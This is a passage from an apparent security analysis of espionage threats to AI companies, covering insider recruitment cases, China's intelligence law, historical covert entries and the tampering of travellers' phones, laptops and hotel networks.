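Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the law, writing that Article 7 is "often misunderstood" and that Western fears about Chinese companies are overblown, as The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) reports. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, said that the law doesn't compel the company to carry out "malicious activities", and that such acts would violate the privacy protected by China's constitution. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, told the Financial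 Times that this argument was "disingenuous" because it left open how Huawei must cooperate. Amnesty International noted that the draft law included a clause on respecting human rights, but concluded that many of the draft's provisions would still conflict with China's legal obligations.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found the Huawei lawyers' case unconvincing for a more basic reason. In *Huawei*, a blog post that reproduces his comments, he argues that the Chinese government can put many kinds of pressure on a company or person besides prosecution, and that it recognises no limits to its power. If he is right, a narrow reading of Article 7 offers little protection. The article also can't be the main source of the danger, because the government could have applied the same pressure without it. Carlsson likewise sees the law as confirming an existing practice that rests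 on power and custom, and thinks it made no practical difference to Chinese citizens.

The law's reach abroad should be judged in the same way. Carlsson reads the duty as applying to Chinese citizens wherever they live. It also covers foreign companies' branches in China, but not their parent companies overseas. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China researchers, describes the growing reach of Chinese law abroad as part of a long-term strategy. The US counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), claimed only that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to help with intelligence work. Chinese police have authority over an employee in Shanghai but not over one in California.

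For employees outside China, the risk of coercion therefore probably depends mostly on what they stand to lose there. A Chinese citizen with no close relatives or property in China, and no plans to return, may be harder to coerce than an American whose parents-in-law live in Shanghai. A company that judged risk by citizenship would get both cases wrong. It would also treat many loyal employees as suspects, when US prosecutors have already brought wrongful cases against Chinese-born scientists.

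### How much the evidence shows

The technology cases in the previous section are much better evidence of inducement than of coercion. Xu Yanjun offered a lecture invitation and money, and Yeo offered paid consulting. Xu had collected photographs of David Zheng's family, which might have been preparation for a threat or just part of an ordinary file on a target. Vassall's case proves that blackmail can produce a long-serving source, but he was a government clerk during the Cold War. The travel restrictions and the 2017 law show that China has powerful ways to pressure people, but it is an inference that its services would use them to make an AI lab's employee hand over secrets.

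Records probably miss some coercion. Someone whose parents have been threatened may fear that going to the police will make things worse. If an official delivers the threat in person in China, American investigators may have no messages or payments to find. An employee who refuses, or quietly resigns, leaves no theft to prosecute. Even when a case reaches court, prosecutors need to prove what the defendant took, but they don't need to prove that someone frightened the defendant into taking it.

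However, coercion may be less common than it appears. A defendant facing years in prison has a reason to claim coercion even if the real motive was money. Services may also use threats less than their powers would allow. The CIA's reasons for discouraging blackmail apply to other countries' sources too. They might apply especially to researchers, because a frightened researcher could leave out a detail that a training method needs to work, and the service might not notice for months.

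Anthropic warned investors, in a filing ahead of its stock market listing in November 2026, that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, Constantin reports. It also said that job applicants with false identities had already targeted the company. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure isn't evidence that anyone has threatened an Anthropic employee.

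## Placed agents, sources recruited in place and volunteers

The two risks in Anthropic's filing differ in when the insider's tie to a state begins. A state that pressures an employee forms the tie after that person joins, whereas an applicant with a false identity may already be working for a state. Some insiders approach a state themselves, so it also matters who made first contact. Insiders fall into five types according to when the tie began and who initiated it.

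| Type of insider | When the tie to the state begins | Who takes the initiative | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed agent | Before the person takes the job | The service | Ji Chaoqun, perhaps Chi Mak |
| Deep-cover officer | Before the person moves to the country | The service, which employs the person as an officer | The Russian network of 2010 |
| Source recruited in place | After the person takes the job | The service, or other officials | Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah at Twitter |
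| Volunteer | After the person decides to steal, and sometimes after the theft | The insider | Aldrich Ames; Linwei Ding is a doubtful case |
| Worker hired under a false identity | Before the person applies | The organisation that runs the worker | North Korean remote IT workers |

A background check can only find a tie that already exists. It might catch a placed agent, but it could not have identified Abouammo and Alzabarah as sources, because they became sources only after Twitter hired them.

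### Ji Chaoqun and Chi Mak

Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago from China in 2013 to study electrical engineering. AP's *Former Chicago Graduate Students Gets 8 Years After Spying for Chinese Government* reports that, according to the charges, MSS officers targeted him shortly before he left. His recruiter was Xu Yanjun, the officer later convicted in the GE Aviation case. It's at least as likely that the MSS found a student who was already going to America as that it sent him there to spy, though people sometimes describe him that way.

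Xu gave Ji the modest task of collecting biographical information on people the MSS might recruit, and Ji bought commercial background reports on eight of them. The eight included Chinese nationals working as engineers and scientists in the United States, some of them for defence contractors, according to the Justice Department's *Former Army Reservist Convicted*. Ji was helping with spotting, using reports that anyone could have bought.

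In 2016 he joined the US Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with skills the armed forces needed. He stated on his application that he had had no contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years, and he didn't mention Xu when an Army officer interviewed him. FCW's *Chinese spy sentenced to 8 years in federal prison* (2023) reports that he saw the Army as a first step and hoped to use citizenship and a security clearance to get a federal cybersecurity job.

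He never got one. The FBI arrested him in September 2018, after he met an undercover agent posing as a Chinese intelligence officer. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Convicted of Acting Within the United States* reports that a jury convicted him in September 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of China, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army, but acquitted him on other charges. He was sentenced to eight years in prison in January 2023 and later received clemency in the same prisoner exchange as Xu.

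The verdict establishes that Ji worked for the MSS and hid it from the Army. He would be a placed agent in the full sense if Xu had told him to enlist, but the verdict doesn't establish that. The MSS is not known to have received anything secret from him in the five years after he arrived.

Chi Mak had far better access. He was born in China, emigrated to the United States in the 1970s and became a citizen. He worked as an engineer at Power Paragon, a Californian company that made electrical power systems for the US Navy. In October 2005 the FBI arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport as they were leaving for China with an encrypted disc. The disc held Mak's files on a quiet electric drive that would make warships harder to detect.

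By then investigators had been watching Mak for more than a year. They had searched his rubbish and pieced together torn-up lists in Chinese of technologies to collect information on, with advice to join professional associations. They had also hidden a camera in his house. In May 2007 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to export defence technology illegally, acting as an unregistered agent of China and lying to investigators. He was sentenced to more than 24 years in prison.

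None of the material on the disc was classified, and Mak's lawyers argued that much of it was already public. The jury still decided that exporting it was illegal. It is unclear how much he had passed on before 2005. An investigator testified that Mak had admitted supplying China with information since 1983, but the interview wasn't recorded and the defence disputed the account.

The same uncertainty makes it unclear whether Mak was placed or recruited in place. Joel Brenner, then the head of US counterintelligence, said in 2008 that Mak had acknowledged being placed in the country more than 20 years earlier. If so, his case is the best public example of a successful long-term placement. But the jury didn't have to decide when his tie to China began, and someone recruited at work in the 1980s would have left much the same evidence in 2005.

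### The Russian officers arrested in 2010

A deep-cover officer is a member of an intelligence service who lives abroad as a private citizen, usually under an invented identity and without diplomatic protection. Russians call such officers "illegals". Unlike a placed agent, a deep-cover officer does not target a particular employer. The officer's job is to meet people and handle sources in the country without any visible link to an embassy.

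On 27 June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people who worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Several had lived as American or Canadian couples for years, with mortgages and children. One man had earned a degree at Harvard and become a management consultant. A woman had worked for a financial firm in New York, where one of her clients raised money for leading Democrats. Moscow had told them to get to know people who influenced US policy and to report what they heard.

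Within two weeks, all ten pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as unregistered agents of Russia. The United States then exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia. Prosecutors charged none of them with espionage, and no public evidence shows that they obtained classified information.

The FBI had followed members of the network for about a decade, so it could limit the damage and had no reason to hurry. It also had help from inside the SVR. In 2011 a Moscow court convicted Alexander Poteyev, a senior SVR officer who had fled to the United States, of betraying the network. Even a well-maintained false identity could not protect the officers from a colleague in Moscow who knew their real names.

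The method may work better than the network's poor results suggest, because the known members were under observation and any that the FBI missed are absent from the record. But even a successful officer of this kind would have been of little direct use against a technology company, because a management consultant hears about strategy but rarely sees source code.

One Russian linked to the investigation had worked at Microsoft. Alexey Karetnikov, who was in his early twenties, spent about nine months there as an entry-level software tester. The United States deported him in July 2010 for immigration violations and did not charge him with spying. US officials said he had obtained nothing. If the SVR did place him there, it got an agent into Microsoft, but in a job with very little access.

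### Two employees at Twitter

In 2014 and 2015 a Saudi official obtained private information about Twitter users through two people who already worked at the company. Ahmad Abouammo, an American, managed partnerships with media organisations and celebrities in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. The details below come from the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), and those about Alzabarah are still allegations because he has never stood trial.

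Abouammo met the official on 13 June 2014, when he arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs". The official worked for a member of the Saudi royal court and wanted Twitter to verify that person's account. Abouammo's job included handling such requests. When they met again in London on 5 December, the official gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for at least $20,000.

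A week after the London meeting, Abouammo looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family who had more than a million followers. He returned to the account repeatedly over the next ten weeks and also looked up a second critic. In February 2015 the official sent $100,000 to a relative of Abouammo's in Lebanon. Two more payments of $100,000 came after Abouammo had left Twitter, while he was passing on Saudi requests to his former colleagues.

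Alzabarah's recruitment took about three months. Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media marketing company, phoned him on 16 February 2015 and met him for dinner that week. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours, while the official was there with a Saudi delegation. A week later he began looking up users' data. By 18 November he had accessed more than 6,000 accounts, most of them in June.

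Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests about the users of at least 33 of those accounts. The company could grant such requests when someone's life was in danger, but Alzabarah could see more than it would have disclosed, including a log of everything a user had done on the site. On 6 June he looked up four accounts in half an hour. Five hours later, the official saved a note describing the same four users, including one user's approximate age and the time he had last logged in.

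That note is unusually good evidence because it shows that the information arrived. In most insider cases, investigators can prove that someone copied a file but not that a foreign government read it.

Neither man needed the data for his work. Alzabarah apparently still had an old permission to use an internal tool for viewing profiles, and Twitter restricted access only after December 2015. According to the New York Times, the company learned of the problem from Western intelligence officials. Managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

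Abouammo stayed in the United States. When the FBI interviewed him at home in October 2018, he went into another room and emailed the agents an invoice for consulting work. According to its metadata, he had created it that day. In August 2022, a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, money laundering, fraud and falsifying records, but acquitted him of some other fraud charges. He was sentenced to three and a half years.

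According to the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo Appendix* (2025), the appeals court agreed in 2024 that the man who paid Abouammo was a foreign official, even under Abouammo's own narrow definition of the term. The Supreme Court later took up the narrower question of whether prosecutors could bring the invoice charge in San Francisco when he had written the invoice in Seattle. That question doesn't affect whether he worked for Saudi Arabia.

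A courtier and a marketing executive recruited the two men, and the complaint describes no elaborate tradecraft. They used a verification request, an office tour and some dinners, none of which would have looked odd at a company that wanted business in the region. The Saudis also knew exactly what information they wanted, and both men could find it by typing in a name.

### Linwei Ding

A volunteer offers a state something it has not asked for, as Aldrich Ames did when he walked into the Soviet embassy. Some volunteers steal first and look for a backer later. Prosecutors argued that the Google engineer Linwei Ding did roughly this, and a jury agreed in January 2026. In August, the judge acquitted him of economic espionage, leaving only the theft convictions.

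Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Law360's *USA v. Ding* summarises testimony from a Google security manager that the pasting removed information identifying the data.

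Counts of what the former Google engineer took vary, probably because they measure different things. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing AI trade secrets. Those pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the system that coordinates thousands of them into a supercomputer. They would help someone build a machine for training large models, but did not include a model's weights.

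Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, sent Ding emails that mentioned an offer to become chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China that winter and met Rongshu's potential investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November he pitched it at a conference in Beijing. A company document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

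Google's monitoring missed the uploads for more than a year and a half. The company noticed Ding only after he uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days after signing it, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

At the end of December, Google learned about the Beijing pitch, suspended Ding's access and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. Investigators also watched footage from the building's entrance and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days when Ding was abroad. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

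On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government or a body it controlled. They didn't have to prove that he had a case officer. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

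The prosecutors' evidence came mostly from late 2023. Ding's presentations to investors quoted Chinese government policy on AI. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match international computing power. An internal memo said that Zhisuan meant to sell its services to state-controlled bodies. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with such bodies since May 2022.

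Chhabria found this unconvincing. At a hearing in June he pointed out that the theft was complete by April 2023, and that plans from September or October were weak evidence of what Ding had intended earlier. Prosecutors replied that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer that December, as part of one continuing crime. But the judge thought they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

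On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), says there was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. It says that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the order as calling his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

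Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing against the theft convictions.

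The US government is still pursuing the connection to China. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three related funds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. It doesn't require proof in court that a government was behind the theft.

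On the public evidence, Ding wasn't a source, because he isn't known to have passed anything to a foreign service. He probably wasn't a volunteer either. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. He looks more like a thief who planned to build a business and hoped the state would become a customer.

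A state could have gained a lot from Ding. If the Shanghai programme had accepted him, officials might have benefited from Google's designs without ever asking for them, and it would be hard to say when he had begun to work for China. He had no training or outside help, yet he went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with far more security staff than most AI start-ups.

### Workers hired under false identities

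North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies on a large scale, mostly to earn money. The workers apply for remote jobs with stolen or invented identities, and helpers in the target country receive their work laptops. One helper, Christina Chapman, kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona. She pleaded guilty in 2025 and received eight and a half years in prison. The scheme placed workers in more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

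A worker of this kind resembles a placed agent, except that the job itself is usually the goal. The worker can still use the access for theft or extortion. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee's laptop began to load malware as soon as it arrived. The company's security team cut the laptop off the same day, and KnowBe4 said it had lost no data.

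Anthropic's statement that applicants with false identities have targeted it is therefore believable, and many companies could say the same. The statement isn't enough to tell whether the applicants were North Koreans looking for a salary, ordinary fraudsters or people working for an intelligence service, and it isn't evidence that any of them were hired.

### Is long-term placement the strongest method?

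A service that places an agent can choose and train the person, and never has to risk approaching an employee who might report it. The agent's behaviour at work may also never change, because they don't have to start hiding a new relationship as a source recruited in place does. If Brenner was right about Mak, China got two decades of access to naval technology this way.

Much can also go wrong when a service places an agent. Ji had spent five years in the United States without reaching a sensitive job, while the Saudi official got useful data within about six months of meeting Abouammo and about three months of the first call to Alzabarah. The official could choose people who already had the access he wanted, whereas a service that places an agent has to guess which access it will need and hope the employer provides it.

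Hiring makes an agent's eventual access harder to predict, because the company decides which team a new employee joins. Karetnikov's job at Microsoft shows that a position at a famous company can be of little use to an intelligence service. At an AI company with good compartmentation, an agent hired to improve a billing system might never see a training method. The agent could ask for a transfer, but that takes more time and the next manager may refuse.

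Long placements also give agents time to change their minds. The KGB sent Jack Barsky, an East German, to New York in 1978 under the name of a dead American child, and he became a programmer at an insurance company. When the KGB ordered him home in 1988, he stayed because he had an American daughter, but told the KGB that he had AIDS and needed treatment. The FBI eventually found him, and he cooperated. An agent placed at an AI company could come to prefer a researcher's salary and stock options to the intelligence service's pay.

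AI companies have been particularly hard to plan for. When Ji left for Chicago in 2013, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so no service could have prepared an agent for either. It seems more practical for a service to recruit a doctoral student in machine learning a year or two before they apply for jobs, when their speciality already suggests which team would hire them. The student's name, degree and publications would all be real, so the relationship with the service would be the only thing for a background check to find.

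Successful placements rarely reach court, but the known cases suggest that placement is a poor way to get something specific quickly. A service that wants the details of next year's training run would probably do better to approach someone already working on it. Placement makes more sense for a state that expects to want an AI company's secrets for the next decade and can tolerate several agents failing.

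## Covert entry and tampering with travellers' devices

An intelligence service that has nobody inside a company can send its own people into the building. Covert entry means entering premises secretly to copy, take, alter or install something. Unlike an ordinary burglar, the service usually wants the entry to stay unnoticed afterwards, because an owner who learns that someone has copied a plan or a code can change it.

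An entry has four stages. The service first carries out a survey, which can take years, to find out what is inside, who guards it and when they leave. A team then gains access by getting past the locks, alarms and people. Once inside, it does its work, such as photographing papers or fitting a microphone, which may take one night. Finally, it leaves without a trace.

### The borrowed Lunik

Around 1960 the CIA took apart a Soviet spacecraft overnight and returned it before its owners noticed it was gone. Finer (1967), a member of the team, described the operation in *The Kidnapping of the Lunik*, written for a classified CIA journal. According to the article, the spacecraft was in a touring exhibition of Soviet industry and looked like a model of the last stage of a Lunik, an early Moon probe. Later press accounts place the operation in Mexico City in late 1959.

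American officers had already spent about 24 hours with the Lunik after the exhibition closed in another city. They found it was a real production item, missing its engine and most of its electronics. The CIA then wanted specialists to examine it again and read the factory markings on its parts.

The survey began with an intercepted shipping manifest, which listed "models of astronomic apparatus" about the size of the Lunik's crate. CIA officers in the next city photographed the crate repeatedly and saw that the only way in was through the roof. The Soviets guarded the exhibits around the clock during the show, so the team had to reach the crate on its way to the railway station. A Soviet checker at the station ticked off each item as it arrived, but he could not contact his colleagues at the exhibition.

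The CIA arranged for the Lunik to be the last load of the day. Once its officers were sure no Soviet escort was following, they stopped the truck, replaced the driver and took it to a rented salvage yard with a high fence. The original driver spent the night in a hotel room under escort. The checker waited a while and then went to supper, and other officers watched him until morning.

Four specialists worked from about 7:30 in the evening until 4:00 in the morning. They prised up roof planks, took off their shoes to avoid scratching the metal and removed about 130 bolts from the base. To reach one compartment they had to cut a wire with a stamped Soviet seal, so they sent the seal out by car and received a duplicate before they finished. Putting one component back took almost an hour because the two men doing it could not see each other's work. The checker found the truck waiting at 7:00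 that morning and showed no surprise. When Finer wrote the article, the CIA still had no sign that the Soviets had found out.

From the markings, analysts identified the probable manufacturer and three suppliers of electrical parts, and learned that this was the fifth stage of its kind. They gained some knowledge of Soviet production, but not enough to build a working rocket. Besides the four specialists, the operation needed two lookouts, drivers and several patrol cars. It also needed help from someone at the exhibition or the trucking company to get the crate onto the last truck. Finer doesn't explain who that was, or whether the original driver was a willing helper.

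### The FBI's break-ins

The Lunik operation was a single opportunity, but the FBI made covert entry routine. According to the Church Committee, a US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, the FBI began breaking into premises for intelligence during the Second World War and continued afterwards without explicit permission from outside the bureau. In the 1960s alone, the FBI and CIA carried out hundreds of break-ins, many against American citizens and organisations. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that some were to install microphones and others to steal things such as membership lists. The committee found that the entries apparently broke state trespass and burglary laws.

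The number of FBI entries is uncertain. In a paper that the committee published, the FBI counted at least 238 entries against 14 domestic targets between 1942 and April 1968. But it had kept the paperwork out of its normal files and destroyed much of it. It also had a statistical appendix on entries cut from one of the committee's draft reports because the figures were secret (FBI, 1976). In 1986 a federal judge found that the FBI had entered the offices of one small party, the Socialist Workers Party, and its youth wing about 200 times between 1958 and 1966, and had copied or removed nearly 10,000 documents. The FBI's count was therefore probably too low.

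FBI director J. Edgar Hoover ordered an end to the practice in July 1966 and repeated the order in January 1967, according to the bureau. It counted at least one entry after the second order.

FBI agents have since carried out covert entries with court approval. A book chapter published by WBUR (2011) describes seven teams of about ten agents who travelled the country to make these entries. One agent, an alarm specialist named Grever, carried out or supervised about a thousand of them. Agents sometimes had to wait for long periods in a storage container or on top of a lift.

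These numbers show that a professional team can enter ordinary offices repeatedly without the occupants finding out. However, the FBI was working in its own country, where it could resolve questions from the police with a phone call. A Chinese or Russian team in San Francisco would have no such protection. The public record also contains far less about foreign services breaking into American companies than about their recruiting people who work there.

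### Iran's nuclear archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran and removed part of an archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons programme.

Planning the raid took two years, according to the Modern War Institute's *Mossad's Raid in Tehran, 2018*, a podcast page from a research centre at the US military academy. Mossad built a replica of the warehouse in another country for rehearsals. It also bought identical Iranian safes and practised cutting them open, according to Business Today's *Before missiles came Mossad* (2026), which draws on a book about the operation. The survey had shown where the alarms and cameras were, and that the two guards left at about 10 p.m. and returned at 7 a.m.

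Fewer than 24 people carried out the break-in, according to a *New York Times* account summarised by BICOM, a British organisation that publishes briefings on Israel. They arrived at 10:30 p.m. and had to leave by 5 a.m. In that time they disabled the alarms, broke through two doors, cut open dozens of safes and loaded half a tonne of material.

They took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports an Israeli estimate that this was about a fifth of the archive, while the Middle East Forum's *Tzvi Kahn on the Heist of Iran's Nuclear Archive* puts it at 20 to 50%. The documents describe a programme, approved by Iran's leaders, to build five nuclear weapons and test one underground. They also indicate that Iran had finished its weapon design by late 2003, although it had hardly begun to produce the nuclear material.

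Iran denied that the documents were genuine and called it "laughably absurd" that it would leave such secrets in a warehouse. Arnold and colleagues saw only part of the collection, in a briefing by Israeli officials, and had no Farsi speakers or authentication experts. They still found the case for authenticity convincing because the documents were so detailed and fitted what was already public. The account of the break-in is harder to check because almost all of it comes from Israelis who were proud of the operation.

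The team could hardly have done this without inside help. Arnold and colleagues were told that very few Iranian officials knew where the archive was, so Israel must have learned the location from one of them, from someone close to them or from intercepted communications. According to a book extract in ThePrint, the team was "most likely" a mixture of Israeli agents and Iranians opposed to the regime.

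Unlike the CIA with the Lunik, Mossad did not try to hide its operation. The Iranians discovered the theft, and as many as 10,000 police and security personnel searched for the team. The team could not realistically have copied everything on the spot, because photographing 55,000 pages in six and a half hours would have meant about 140 pages a minute. Original documents were also more persuasive than copies to the governments Israel wanted to convince.

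A thief stealing digital files would have less to carry. But the Lunik and the archive were both unguarded for one night, whereas a large data centre is staffed at all hours. An office that holds notes and laptops is more likely to be empty at night.

### Inspection at the border

Intelligence services also have the advantage of home ground when a target travels to them. An engineer who flies to Beijing or Moscow enters a country where the border guards, the police and sometimes the hotel staff may help the service. An officer there can ask for the engineer's phone instead of breaking in to get it.

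Massistant is an Android app that Chinese police use to copy data from phones in their possession. Lookout, an American mobile security company, described it in July 2025. An officer connects an unlocked phone to a computer, installs the app and grants it permissions. The app then collects location data, text messages, pictures, audio and contacts, and can also copy messages from apps such as Signal and Telegram. These apps encrypt messages in transit, but police can still copy them from a phone once its owner has unlocked it.

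Lookout traced Massistant to Meiya Pico, a major Chinese supplier of police forensic equipment that has since changed its name. It judged Massistant to be the successor to MFSocket, an app researchers had found in 2019. Massistant is meant to delete itself when the officer unplugs the phone, but sometimes it fails to, and people have asked about it on Chinese internet forums after dealing with the police. Deleting it then doesn't help much, because the police already have the data.

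The evidence that Chinese officers use Massistant on foreign business travellers is weaker. Lookout mentioned anecdotal reports of such searches and cited rules in force since July 2024 that allow state security officers to inspect electronic devices without a warrant. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) has denied that ordinary visitors will have their phones searched on arrival.

In 2019, journalists from several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, documented border guards using an earlier app at a crossing from Kyrgyzstan into Xinjiang, the region where China was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs. The guards took travellers' phones, asked for the passcodes and installed the app, known as BXAQ or Fengcai, on the Android ones. Independent security researchers who examined the app found that it copied contacts, call records, text messages and calendar entries.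 It also compared the phone's files with a list of more than 73,000 items, which ranged from extremist propaganda to writings by the Dalai Lama.

BXAQ was designed to find people the authorities considered suspicious, and nothing in the analyses indicates that it looked for trade secrets. But a researcher's contacts and messages would help a case officer decide which colleagues to approach.

Democracies also search travellers' devices. US border officers searched about 47,000 in the year to September 2024, or roughly one traveller in 10,000. At that rate, most of a company's staff will probably never have a phone inspected at any border. But the rate is a poor guide to the risk for an engineer whom a state has already identified, because the state can single that person out for a search.

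### A laptop in a hotel room

Travellers who get their data through the border safely usually still leave a laptop in their hotel room when they go to dinner. In 2009 Joanna Rutkowska, a Polish security researcher, named tampering with an unattended laptop the "evil maid" attack, after a hotel cleaner who has a few minutes alone with the machine.

Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on the drive until the owner enters a passphrase. Someone who steals the laptop while it is switched off, or copies its drive, can't read the contents without that passphrase. But the program that prompts for the passphrase has to run before anything is unscrambled. Rutkowska showed that an intruder could replace this program with one that looked the same but also recorded what the owner typed. The intruder could then return, collect the passphrase and unlock the drive.

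Verified boot is designed to stop this. When the laptop starts, a component that an intruder can't easily change checks the digital signature of the first piece of software before running it. That software checks the next piece, and so on until the operating system has loaded. If someone has altered a piece, its signature no longer matches, and the laptop refuses to run it or warns the owner. Most modern laptops and phones have some form of this protection, although researchers and criminals have found ways around particular versions.

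| What someone does to the laptop | What disk encryption does | What verified boot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the drive while the laptop is off | Protects the files if the passphrase is strong | Nothing |
| Takes the laptop while it is asleep | May fail, because the key is still in memory | Nothing |
| Alters the start-up software | Doesn't prevent it | Usually blocks the altered software |
| Adds hardware that records typing | Doesn't prevent it | Usually nothing |
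| Films the owner typing the passphrase | Fails if they can also reach the laptop | Nothing |

The last two rows matter most in a country where the intelligence service has the hotel's cooperation, because the service can prepare the room before the guest arrives. A laptop that its owner switches off and never leaves alone is much safer than one with better software left in the hotel safe, because the hotel also has a key to the safe.

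Evidence that states covertly access travellers' devices comes mainly from the press. In 2008 the Associated Press reported that US officials were investigating whether China had copied the contents of a laptop left unattended during Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's visit to Beijing, but no public finding followed.

The best-known account concerns a Syrian official who stayed at a hotel in Kensington, London, in late 2006. According to *Der Spiegel* in 2009, he left his laptop in the room and Israeli agents installed a program on it that copied its contents. The magazine reported that the files included construction plans and hundreds of photographs of a building in the Syrian desert. Israel concluded that the building was a nuclear reactor and bombed it in September 2007.

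David Makovsky wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that Mossad instead took the decisive photographs from a computer at the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in March 2007. Both entries may have happened, or one account may be wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency later judged that the building was very likely a reactor, so Israel evidently had good information, but that doesn't show which computer it came from. Either way, Israel took the files in a European city where neither the police nor the hotel was working for it.

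### Hotel networks

Travellers who never leave their laptops unattended can still be attacked through hotel Wi-Fi. In November 2014 Kaspersky, the Russian security company, described a group it called DarkHotel, which had been attacking business travellers in Asia for several years. The group had compromised the networks of some luxury hotels. When a chosen guest logged on to the Wi-Fi with a surname and room number, a message offered an update for software such as Adobe Flash. Guests who accepted it installed a program that let the group inspect their computer and add tools to record typing and steal passwords.

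The group appeared to know when its targets would arrive and leave, and it removed its files from the hotel network afterwards. Its victims included chief executives, sales directors and senior research staff. Kaspersky's researchers took computers to hotels where such attacks had happened, hoping to attract one, but their computers were not attacked. They took this as a sign that the group chose its targets individually.

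Kaspersky found that the DarkHotel attackers probably spoke Korean, but it didn't name a government. It also found that the group spread malicious files indiscriminately over file-sharing networks, which is odd for a careful intelligence service. Once DarkHotel controlled a hotel's network, it needed no one in the building, unlike the Russian officers who attacked hotel Wi-Fi from nearby.

A state can do the same thing through its internet providers. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that a group it calls Secret Blizzard, which the US government links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), had been targeting foreign embassies in Moscow this way. A diplomat's computer was sent to a login page like those at hotels and airports, then offered a download disguised as Kaspersky antivirus software. The download installed a certificate that made the computer trust the attackers' websites. Travellers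 using a local connection in Moscow could not have avoided this by choosing a better hotel.

A virtual private network, which encrypts traffic between the laptop and a server elsewhere, protects against much of this once it connects, but a hotel's log-on page often has to load first. DarkHotel and Secret Blizzard both targeted people at that stage, and both needed them to accept a download. A company can therefore reduce the risk considerably by preventing staff from installing software while they travel.

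### Phones returned after detention

Kirill Parubets, a Russian programmer who had been living in Ukraine, returned to Russia in 2023 to deal with paperwork. In April 2024 FSB officers searched his Moscow flat, accused him of sending money to Ukraine and beat him until he gave up the password to his Android phone. He spent 15 days in detention, and the officers told him he would face life in prison unless he helped them spy on a Ukrainian contact.

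After his release he collected the phone from the FSB's headquarters and noticed a strange notification. He took the phone to First Department, a Russian legal aid group, which worked with Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In December 2024 the two groups reported that someone had installed an altered version of Cube Call Recorder, a genuine call-recording app. It could track the phone's location, record calls and the screen, log typing and read messages in encrypted apps. Most of these functions were in a hidden second part of the app.

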